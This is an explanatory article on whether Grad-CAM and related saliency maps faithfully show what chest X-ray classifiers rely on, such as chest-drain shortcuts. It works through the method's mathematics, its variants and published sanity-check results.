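# Do saliency maps such as Grad-CAM show what a medical image classifier relies on, and does steering its features during training work better?

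## What is a saliency map, and what would make it faithful?

A saliency map scores each part of an image by how much it supposedly matters to a model's output. Software usually draws it as a heatmap over the original image, with warm colours where the score is high. In radiology the model is often a classifier, which takes a scan and returns a probability for each of several diseases, and the heatmap is meant to show which part of the scan led to the answer. Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods, computes the map by combining a network's internal activations with gradients of its output. Another way to address concerns about what a classifier relies on is to push it towards the right evidence during training.

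### From pixels to a probability

A computer stores a grey-scale X-ray as a grid of brightness values. A convolutional neural network processes this grid in layers. Each layer has a set of small filters, often three cells by three, and slides every filter across the grid. At each position, it multiplies the filter's numbers by the values underneath and adds up the products. The output of one filter is a feature map, a grid of activations that are high where the filter's pattern is present and low elsewhere. The next layer applies its own filters to those feature maps. Early filters respond mostly to edges and textures, and later ones to larger structures such as a rib or a length of tubing. The grids also shrink along the way. In DenseNet-121, a network common in chest X-ray research, an image of 224 by 224 pixels ends up as 1,024 feature maps of seven by seven cells, still laid out roughly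 like the image.

The network then averages each final feature map into a single number, and its last layer takes a weighted sum:

class score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b

Here f₁ is the average of the first feature map, w₁ is its weight for the disease in question, and b is a constant. The class score, or logit, can be any number. For a yes-or-no finding, a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. Training gradually adjusts all the filters and weights to bring the probabilities closer to the labels on the training images. Nothing in this procedure specifies which part of the image the model should use.

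Vision transformers, the other main design, first cut the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. An operation called self-attention then mixes the tokens in every layer, so information can cross the whole image in a single step, whereas a small convolutional filter covers only neighbouring cells. By the last layer, a token that started as a patch of lung may carry information about the whole chest. In the original design, an extra class token gathers information from all the patches, and the model computes the class score from that token.

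That matters for heatmaps because methods designed for convolutional networks assume that each cell in the grid still corresponds to a place in the image. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 map methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. A method's good result on one type of network is therefore weak evidence that it will work well on the other.

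### Why hospitals want a map

Most saliency maps are post-hoc, meaning they are computed from a trained model without changing it. This is a large practical advantage because a hospital or vendor can add a map to an existing product. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, reports that post-hoc methods dominate because opaque models are common in clinical tools.

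A radiologist who receives only "pneumothorax, 94%" has little to check. A heatmap offers a place to look and might reveal that the prediction rests on the wrong evidence. Developers also want maps, to catch faults before a product reaches patients. Regulators ask for transparency, though they do not prescribe heatmaps. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to let users interpret the output, but this duty starts only in August 2028 for AI inside such devices.

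Researchers use explanation methods far more often than they test them. The same review cites a survey of 490 radiology studies, published between January 2016 and January 2021, that used deep learning to go from image to diagnosis. Of these, 179 included an explanation method, and only one formally measured the quality of its explanations.

### The chest drain

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. Many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" in a hospital's archive were therefore taken with the drain already in place. A classifier can score well on these X-rays by detecting the tube.

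The drain is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. Shortcuts occur across medical imaging. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists chest drains, pen marks in photographs of skin lesions, and the patient's position in COVID-19 X-rays.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, came across the drain problem by reviewing a classifier's mistakes. A radiologist on the team noticed that the pneumothorax cases the classifier missed very often had no drain. The team then labelled the drains in the test set and found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one.

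They measured the damage with AUROC, the chance that a classifier's score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two patients with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two patients without one get 0.6 and 0.2. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order (all but 0.4 and 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier reached 0.87 overall, 0.94 on pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 on those without. The cases without a drain matter most because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign.

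An average can hide such a failure almost completely. Take 100 X-rays:

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 45 | 5 |
| No collapsed lung | 5 | 45 |

A classifier that detects only the drain gets 90 of these right. Its AUROC is also 0.90, if ties count as half. But it misses all five untreated patients and raises a false alarm on all five patients whose lung has re-expanded with the drain still in place. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any of the four cells, is therefore 0%. Calculating it requires drain labels and enough images in the rare cells, and hospital datasets often lack both.

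Even a large performance gap between groups does not prove that a classifier uses the drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that scans with drains were also more numerous and better labeled, and either difference could raise performance on that group.

### Reliance

A model relies on something in an image if changing that thing alone would change the model's output. Fel, Kowal and colleagues use essentially this criterion in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire. They point out that an outside observer can't determine what a model relies on from its input and output alone, because reliance is a property of the computation between them.

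Real patients do not come in pairs that differ only in a drain. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) approximated such pairs with an image generator they had trained on chest X-rays. They took X-rays showing both a pneumothorax and a drain, then used the generator to remove the pneumothorax while keeping the region of the drain fixed. Their classifier was right on 93.3% of ordinary test images, but on only 17.9% of the roughly 630 edited images, where the correct answer was always "no pneumothorax".

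Poor editing could have caused the drop, so the team ran the same images through a second classifier, which they had also trained to outline pneumothoraces and drains. Its accuracy fell much less, from 93.7% to 81.7%, so the first classifier depended little on the collapsed lung. The evidence that it depended on the drain is slightly weaker, because the editors deliberately kept the drain but may also have left other signs that the patient had been treated. Erasing only the drain would test this more directly.

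### Localization, consistency and faithfulness

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) separates three properties that are easy to confuse when judging a heatmap over one of these X-rays.

Localization is the overlap between the map and a region that experts marked. If a radiologist outlines the pneumothorax and most of the map's heat falls inside the outline, localization is good. Measuring it requires only the map and the outline, not the classifier's behaviour.

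Transformation consistency means that the map moves with the image. If the X-ray is flipped left to right, the highlighted area should flip with it, and if the margins are cropped, the highlight should stay on the same anatomy. A map that highlights the drain both before and after the flip passes this test.

A saliency map is faithful to the extent that it marks what the model relies on, whether or not that is medically sensible. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) requires the map to identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. By that standard, a map that marks just the edge of the lung is only partly faithful if the classifier also uses the drain.

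With a classifier that uses just one of the two cues, the cases are these:

| | Heat on the drain | Heat on the collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier relies on the drain | Faithful, poor localization | Unfaithful, good localization |
| Classifier relies on the lung | Unfaithful, poor localization | Faithful, good localization |

The top left cell is a faithful map of a bad classifier. Poolpol and colleagues call maps of this sort clinically uninformative, which is fair for a doctor trying to find the collapse. But for someone auditing the classifier, this map is the most useful of the four because it shows that the fault lies in what the classifier learned.

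The top right cell is the dangerous case, because the heat sits where a radiologist would expect it while the prediction comes from the tube. The map looks identical to the one in the cell below. Heat can land on a lesion for reasons unrelated to the decision, such as the structure of the image or the way the software prepared it. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) states that a method is a poor explanation method if it outlines the disease correctly while the real reason for the prediction lies elsewhere.

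Language model researchers similarly distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Localization is close to a numerical measure of plausibility because it measures how well a map agrees with an expert's expectations. A high localization score therefore cannot rule out an unfaithful map (the top right cell).

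### Encoded is not the same as used

A model can encode information without relying on it. It encodes the information if someone can read it off the model's internal activations. Suppose a network reduces an X-ray to two numbers, *a* for signs of collapse and *d* for signs of a drain. One classifier computes its score as 2*a* + 0*d*, another as 0.5*a* + 3*d*. Both encode the drain, but only the second relies on it. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of such numbers, and a drain corresponds to a direction across many of them, but the same distinction applies. If the last layer takes a weighted sum, its reliance on the drain is zero exactly when the weights have no component along the drain's direction.

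Earlier researchers froze a disease classifier, replaced its last layer and trained the new layer to predict patients' race. It succeeded, which suggested that race might be influencing the diagnoses. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) replied in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that the new layer has new weights, so the original layer may give the same information no weight.

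*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports on small classifiers, called probes, attached to successive blocks of a medical image model. On one dataset, probes on the later blocks gave higher pneumothorax confidence to X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax than to X-rays with neither. This suggests that the drain is mixed up with the disease inside the network, but the confidence scores came from the probes, and the model's own output could behave differently.

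Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, compared how well patient characteristics can be read from a model's activations with how much they help it detect chest findings. They could read a patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.942. When they subtracted that signal and retrained the final layer, the AUROC for chest findings fell by less than 0.001 on average. Heart failure was harder to read, at 0.774, but subtracting it lowered the AUROC for chest findings by 0.018. The method removes only what a weighted sum can detect, and a more flexible classifier could still recover sex afterwards. Because the final layer was retrained each time, the results measure how much the information helps, which is not quite the same as how much a given classifier uses it.

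A classifier can also rely on several features to different degrees. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a pneumothorax classifier on data in which chest drains and disease usually occurred together. Its AUROC was 0.995 on test images with both or neither, but 0.226, far worse than guessing, on images with only one. One would expect this if the classifier scored patients with a drain and no collapse above patients with a collapse and no drain. When the researchers rescaled the scores separately for patients with and without a drain, the AUROC became 0.73 on both sets. They conclude that the network still encoded the disease. Since the rescaling changed only the final score, that score must already have reflected the disease to some extent, though the drain affected it more. A faithful map of this classifier would have to highlight both the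 collapsed lung and the drain, and the drain more strongly.

Drawing that map would not change the classifier, whereas steering it during training would change its weights, ideally until the drain no longer affected the score. Since one method describes the classifier and the other alters it, they should be compared on the evidence for what the classifier relies on, not on accuracy. The map is supported if the output shifts when the highlighted feature changes and holds steady when other features do. To test the steered classifier, a drain can be added or removed with the lungs untouched, which should leave the diagnosis unchanged.

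## What does Grad-CAM compute, and what does it leave out?

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) combines activations and gradients from a trained network. The activations in the last feature maps show where in the image each pattern occurs, and the gradients of a class score measure how strongly each activation affects that score. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed the method to work on any convolutional network without changing or retraining the network.

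### From gradients to a heatmap

If raising one activation by 0.01 raises the class score by 0.03, the gradient of the score with respect to that activation is 3. If the score falls by 0.03 instead, the gradient is −3. A single backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives the gradients for every activation in a layer.

For a DenseNet-121 and an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, a Grad-CAM map for pneumothorax takes four steps:

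1. Run the X-ray through the network and keep the 1,024 final feature maps, each seven by seven cells. Write Aᵏ for feature map number k.
2. Compute the gradient of the pneumothorax score with respect to each of these 50,176 activations.
3. Average the 49 gradients that belong to each feature map. The result, αₖ, is that map's channel weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the products cell by cell, and replace negative totals with zero.

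In symbols, with y for the class score and Z for the number of cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Grad-CAM map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Software then divides the 49 values by the largest, so the highest value is always 1. It enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it in. A map for another disease on the same X-ray uses the same feature maps with different gradients, so it can highlight a different place.

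### Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients

The simplest gradient method takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel instead of the feature maps. Its maps are as detailed as the image but noisy, and Selvaraju and colleagues note that such pixel-level maps look nearly identical for different classes, such as a cat and a dog in the same photograph.

A gradient can also be zero for a feature that mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would have been 0 without the input. Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image, often a black one, turns it gradually into the real image and averages each pixel's gradient along the way:

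attribution of a pixel = (pixel value − baseline value) × average gradient along the path

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, but they depend on which baseline is used. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero attribution however the network uses it. This is a problem for pneumothorax, because air looks dark on an X-ray.

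Grad-CAM values don't add up to anything in general. They nearly do for one very common type of network.

### A breakdown of the score

DenseNet-121's class score is a weighted sum of averaged feature maps plus a constant, the bias, and the same goes for ResNets, another popular family. Raising any one cell of feature map k by 1 therefore raises the score by wₖ/Z, where wₖ is the weight of that feature map in the last layer. Since this gradient is the same in every cell, averaging it changes nothing, and the formula becomes:

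Grad-CAM map = (1/Z) × ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the sum in the brackets before Grad-CAM existed, and called it the class activation map, or CAM. The method needed a network that ended in average pooling and one linear layer, so Zhou and colleagues replaced the last layers of several well-known networks with that ending and retrained them. In most cases, classification performance fell by 1–2%. Grad-CAM doesn't require changing or retraining the network, but on a standard DenseNet or ResNet it equals the positive part of the class activation map, divided by a constant.

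If H and W are the height and width of the grid, the cells of the full class activation map, negative ones included, add up to

H × W × (score − bias)

because the map contains the same products as the score, before the averaging. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, checked the equivalence with Grad-CAM on eight X-rays. After they undid the division by H × W, the two maps agreed to within 0.00002, against a peak value of 31.25.

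A hypothetical network with two 2×2 feature maps shows how the sum works. The first map responds to the edge of a collapsed lung and has a weight of 2. The second responds to normal lung markings, which count against a collapse, and has a weight of −1. The bias is zero.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
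| Full class activation map | 8 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Displayed Grad-CAM map | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two feature maps average 1 and 0.5, so the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The four cells of the full map add up to 8 − 2 = 6, which is four times the score.

Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the map spatially rearranges the evidence in the score and is not an independent measurement. It accounts for the score even when some of that evidence is misleading. Suppose the first feature map also responds to a fold of skin, which can resemble the edge of a collapsed lung. The score then rises and heat appears on the fold, because both come from the same activation and the same weight. A radiologist can catch the mistake by recognising the fold, but that takes knowledge the map doesn't provide. The map does add the location of the evidence to the score of 1.5.

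### Missing negative evidence

The displayed map in the example doesn't show the −2. If the bottom right cell of the second feature map were 12 instead of 2, the score would drop from 1.5 to −1 and the probability of pneumothorax from 82% to 27%, but the displayed map would not change.

Dividing by the largest value also removes information about how strong the evidence is overall. If the 4 were 0.4 and the second feature map were all zeros, the score would be only 0.2, but the top left cell would be just as hot. The map also omits the bias, even though a bias of −3 would be enough to change the original prediction from yes to no.

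Selvaraju and colleagues used a ReLU to remove negative values from the map because they expected those values to belong to other objects in the picture. They tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by drawing a box around the highlighted area and comparing it with the object's true position. Without the ReLU, the error rate rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is a large effect, but the test measures how well the map locates the object, not how faithfully it shows what the classifier relies on. In the same test, replacing all gradients with their absolute values lowered the error slightly, from 59.65% to 58.19%, although this erases the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it.

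*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) defends the ReLU on other grounds. It calls the ReLU a heuristic, but argues that the map should highlight cells with a positive contribution, provided that the software removes negative values only after adding up the feature maps. This is reasonable if the question is what raised the score, but for a yes-or-no diagnosis, a doctor may also want to know what lowered it. To find out, Selvaraju and colleagues suggest reversing the sign of the gradients before step 3. In the example, the reversed map highlights only the bottom right cell.

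### HiResCAM

Some networks have no average pooling at the end. Their last layer gives every position in every feature map its own weight, so the same pattern can raise the score in one place and lower it in another. Averaging the gradients over positions erases this difference. Take a single feature map and no bias:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
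| Gradient | 6 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution to the score | 6 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM, before scaling | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 6 − 4 = 2. The average gradient is (6 − 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1, so Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by 1, and its heatmap peaks in the top-right cell. But that cell lowered the score by 4, so setting it to zero would raise the score from 2 to 6.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed leaving out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

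HiResCAM map = Σₖ (∂y/∂Aᵏ) ⊙ Aᵏ

where ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell. In the example this gives 6 and −4, the true contributions. Whether the two methods agree depends on how the network ends, assuming that both use the last convolutional layer:

| End of the network | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, then one linear layer (DenseNet, ResNet) | Matches the contributions | Identical to Grad-CAM |
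| One linear layer with a weight for each position | Can highlight the wrong cells | Matches the contributions |
| Several fully connected layers (the original VGG) | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Replacing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM therefore changes nothing on a standard DenseNet-121. To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to modify a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-34 so that each ended in one linear layer without pooling. They trained both to recognise 20 kinds of object in photographs. For every kind, the Grad-CAM maps differed from the locations the networks had used, while the HiResCAM maps matched them exactly, which the proof had already guaranteed.

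They also measured how much the maps overlapped with the objects' outlines, dividing the shared area by the combined area. Grad-CAM scored slightly higher on both networks, with 31.8% versus 29.1% on the ResNet and 29.4% versus 28.9% on the DenseNet. Crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. Anyone choosing between the two methods by eye would therefore probably have chosen Grad-CAM, even though its contributions were wrong.

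Draelos and Carin show two lung findings on chest CT scans for which HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM, applied to the same network and scan, highlighted the heart and the body wall. A developer who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have started looking for a shortcut that did not exist. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

*On the evaluation of deep learning interpretability methods for medical images* compares Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on X-rays, skin lesions and tissue slides, using networks with a separate weight for each position. HiResCAM did better in seven of eight experiments on a score for how much the output falls as noise replaces the highlighted regions. It also did better in all eight on a score for how little the map changes when slight noise is added to the image, although a stable map can still be wrong.

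Grad-CAM can highlight regions that have no effect on the output. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network similar to VGG that could not use the lower part of the image. Grad-CAM and most related methods still gave positive scores there. The second example shows one way this can happen. If the bottom left cell had an activation of 3 and its gradient were still zero, Grad-CAM would multiply the 3 by the average gradient of 1, giving this cell the highest score in the map. HiResCAM would multiply the 3 by the cell's own gradient, which is zero.

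### A coarse grid under a smooth picture

Even a map that matches the contributions exactly shows them for cells in the last feature maps, not for individual pixels. Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet-121 reduces a 320 by 320 pixel X-ray to a 10 by 10 grid. Enlarging the map to the size of the X-ray turns 100 numbers into 102,400 coloured pixels, and the smooth outlines come from interpolation between neighbouring cells.

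If the X-ray covers about 40 centimetres of the patient, each cell covers about four centimetres. A chest drain is usually no more than a centimetre thick and lies in the same space as the leaked air, so the drain and part of the pneumothorax can easily fall in the same cell. A classifier that uses either one could produce heat in that cell.

When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to help outline objects in photographs, it missed the thin frames of some bicycles, which they suggest was due to the 14 by 14 grid. Zhou and colleagues compared the original GoogLeNet, which has a 7 by 7 grid, with a version they had altered to have a 14 by 14 grid. The altered network had a localization error of 43.0%, compared with 49.3% for the original, even though it was slightly worse at classifying the images. They had also changed and retrained other layers, so the finer grid may not account for the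 whole improvement.

Taking the map from an earlier layer gives a finer grid without retraining. But earlier layers respond to simpler patterns, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that the highlighted areas matched the object less well the closer the layer was to the input. The map also no longer has an exact relation to the score, because the layers between them are not a simple weighted sum.

A cell can also depend on much more of the image than the square beneath it. The area that can influence it, its receptive field, grows with every layer. In DenseNet-121, the receptive field of a cell in the last grid is about 2,000 pixels wide, so on an image 320 pixels wide, every such cell can in principle depend on every pixel. The pixels near the centre of the receptive field usually count most, which is why the maps line up with the image as well as they do, but the Grad-CAM formula doesn't guarantee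 that they will.

We therefore can't use the breakdown of the score to predict exactly how the score would change if part of the X-ray were covered. Setting one cell of the last grid to zero lowers the score by exactly that cell's contribution, but painting over the matching square of the X-ray can change all the other cells as well.

### Position without content

Step 4 adds up the feature maps, so the result doesn't show which ones the heat came from. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) points out that several feature maps can be active in the same region while detecting different patterns. A value of 6 in a cell could come entirely from a map that responds to tubing, or half from that map and half from one that responds to the edge of a collapsed lung. Contributions of 5 from one pattern and −5 from another cancel out, so the region stays cold even though the classifier relies on both.

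*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives the example of bird classification, where heatmaps usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species. The maps for different birds look almost identical, and they don't show whether the network used the colour, the texture or the shape of the beak. Similarly, a heatmap that highlights a lung tumour doesn't show a doctor whether the classifier used the tumour's size, its ragged edge or its brightness.

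Other properties have no position in the image. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study, notes that general attributes such as colour and image quality cannot be tied to individual pixels, and that a heatmap may lead people to give them too little weight. In an X-ray, these could include the exposure or a particular scanner's contrast. If pneumothorax were more common in images from one hospital's machines, a classifier could use the overall look of the image, and the heatmap would still highlight some part of it.

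*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an experiment with networks trained on pictures that had captions written on them. Fifty people judged from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. They answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The experiment covered two saliency methods and did not test Grad-CAM in particular. But the picture and the caption each had a clear position in the image, which should have made the task easier than telling a tumour's edge from its brightness.

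### Grad-CAM on transformers

Vision transformers have no feature maps, so applying Grad-CAM to one requires a substitute, commonly the patch tokens. Chapagai and colleagues used the transformer ViT-B/16, which cuts their X-rays into 400 patches and represents each as a token of 768 numbers. They treated each of the 768 positions in the token as a channel and summed its gradients over the 400 patches to get a weight. For each patch, they then added up the token's numbers multiplied by these weights and set negative results to zero. Arranging the 400 results in the patches' original order gives a 20 by 20 grid.

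The transformer's grid is finer than DenseNet's, but its link to the score is weaker because self-attention has already mixed information between the patches and the weighted sum no longer adds up to the score. Chapagai and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as a weak explainer for their transformer.

The choice of layer also matters. A standard vision transformer computes its score from the class token, so changing a patch token after the last layer has no effect on the score. The patch tokens' gradients are zero there, and the map is blank. Some versions avoid this by taking the weights from the class token's gradients instead. After the last layer, these versions produce a normal-looking heatmap from patch tokens that can no longer affect the output.

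Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, counted well over 100 plausible maps that one ViT-B/16 can produce for a single image and class, depending on the layer, where in the layer the values are taken, and how they are weighted. On a photograph of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog, some the surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the dog. Intermediate layers often gave more plausible maps than the last layer. One photograph cannot establish which version is most faithful, and the researchers do not recommend any.

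They then read 175 papers that had applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work describing one, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. A reader cannot reproduce such a heatmap unless the paper specifies the layer, the values and the weighting. Researchers could also have tried several versions and published the one that looked best, whether or not they meant to mislead.

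## Does the map depend on what the model has learned?

If a heatmap shows what a classifier has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a randomization test based on this idea. A network with random weights contains no information about collapsed lungs, so if its map matches the trained network's map, the highlights must come from something other than training, such as the image itself.

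### Randomizing weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the layers of a trained network one after another, from last to first, and recomputed the map after each step. In a second version, they randomized a single layer and left the rest intact. They compared each new map with the original using several measures, including rank correlation, which is 1 if the pixels rank in the same order in both maps and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

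The researchers also ran a test that changed the training data instead of the weights. They shuffled the labels across the images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It did no better than guessing on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the maps could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

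The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, which the researchers counted as a pass. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, however many layers the researchers randomized. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients at every ReLU on the way back to the image, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map to add detail. Grad-CAM did not clearly pass on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch. On this measure, its maps for one large network stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two failing methods.

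The maps that failed still looked plausible. Adebayo and colleagues found them strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks abrupt changes in brightness without using a model or training data. In a photograph of a bird, an edge detector traces the bird, which is what most people expect a bird classifier to use. In a chest X-ray, it would trace the ribs, the drain and the edge of a collapsed lung, so a radiologist looking for any of these would find it highlighted.

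With Integrated Gradients, the bird remained recognisable after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost immediately. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, traced the bird's visibility to the formula, which multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline. With a black baseline, a pixel of 0.9 gets nine times the attribution of a pixel of 0.1 if their average gradients are equally large, even when those gradients are random. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third randomized layer onwards.

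### Arun and colleagues' chest X-rays

These experiments used photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, which a radiology journal published in 2021, brought the test to medical images. They judged eight methods on four criteria:

- localization
- sensitivity to weight randomization
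- repeatability, the similarity of maps from two training runs of the same architecture
- reproducibility, the similarity of maps from two different architectures

They used 10,675 X-rays with outlines of each pneumothorax and 14,863 with boxes around each area of pneumonia. On each dataset they trained an InceptionV3 and a DenseNet-121. The models reached AUROCs between 0.889 and 0.936.

To measure localization, the researchers treated each pixel's heat as a prediction that the pixel lies inside the marked region. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the region, and recall is the share of the region that the map highlights. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) combines the two over all possible cut-offs for counting a pixel as highlighted, and a perfect map scores 1. The researchers set a low benchmark by averaging all the marked regions from the training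 and validation images into one map and using it for every patient. They set a high benchmark by training networks directly on the marked regions.

| AUPRC | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Same map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

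XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients but scores whole regions instead of pixels, was the only method to beat the fixed map. Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the fixed map on pneumothorax and scored below it on pneumonia. For Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, maps from a fully random network matched the pneumonia boxes about as well as maps from the trained network did, so some of their localization did not come from training.

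For the randomization test, Arun and colleagues used SSIM to compare each method's maps of the same X-ray from the trained network and a fully random one. A method passed if these maps were less similar than its maps of different X-rays were on average.

| SSIM after randomization (limit) | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.250 (0.239), fail | 0.173 (0.200), pass |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 (0.314), fail | 0.253 (0.315), pass |
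| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 (0.239), fail | 0.230 (0.212), fail |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.567 (0.501), fail | 0.324 (0.600), pass |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (0.435), pass | 0.369 (0.542), pass |
| XRAI | 0.814 (0.631), fail | 0.723 (0.646), fail |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.355 (0.359), pass | 0.234 (0.299), pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 (0.627), pass | 0.494 (0.564), pass |

Grad-CAM passed the randomization test on both datasets, but on pneumothorax it passed by only 0.005, with a reported spread of 0.106. On the same dataset, Guided Backpropagation passed and plain gradients failed, the reverse of what Adebayo and colleagues had found. Guided Backpropagation fell below its limit only after every layer had been randomized. Whether a method passes therefore depends heavily on where researchers set the limit.

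*Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2023) applied the four criteria to six methods on X-rays of arms and hands. Three methods passed the randomization test, but Grad-CAM did not. In the full paper, *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024), five of the six passed that test, including Grad-CAM. The results for four methods differed between the two versions, although both used the same collection of X-rays. No method met all four criteria in either version, or in the study by Arun and colleagues.

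### Retrained networks and different architectures

Arun and colleagues also used SSIM to compare maps between two separately trained InceptionV3 networks (repeatability) and between InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 (reproducibility), with 0.5 as the low baseline. Grad-CAM scored below 0.5 in both comparisons for pneumothorax and above 0.5 in both for pneumonia. XRAI was the most consistent method, scoring 0.643 for repeatability and 0.487 for reproducibility on pneumothorax, and 0.836 and 0.754 on pneumonia. The outputs of two networks trained to outline pneumothoraces were much more similar, with an SSIM of 0.976.

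Venkatesh and colleagues compared the maps with radiologists, measuring overlap as shared area divided by combined area. The six methods scored 0.427 to 0.551 between training runs and 0.250 to 0.502 between architectures, while the radiologists scored 0.613.

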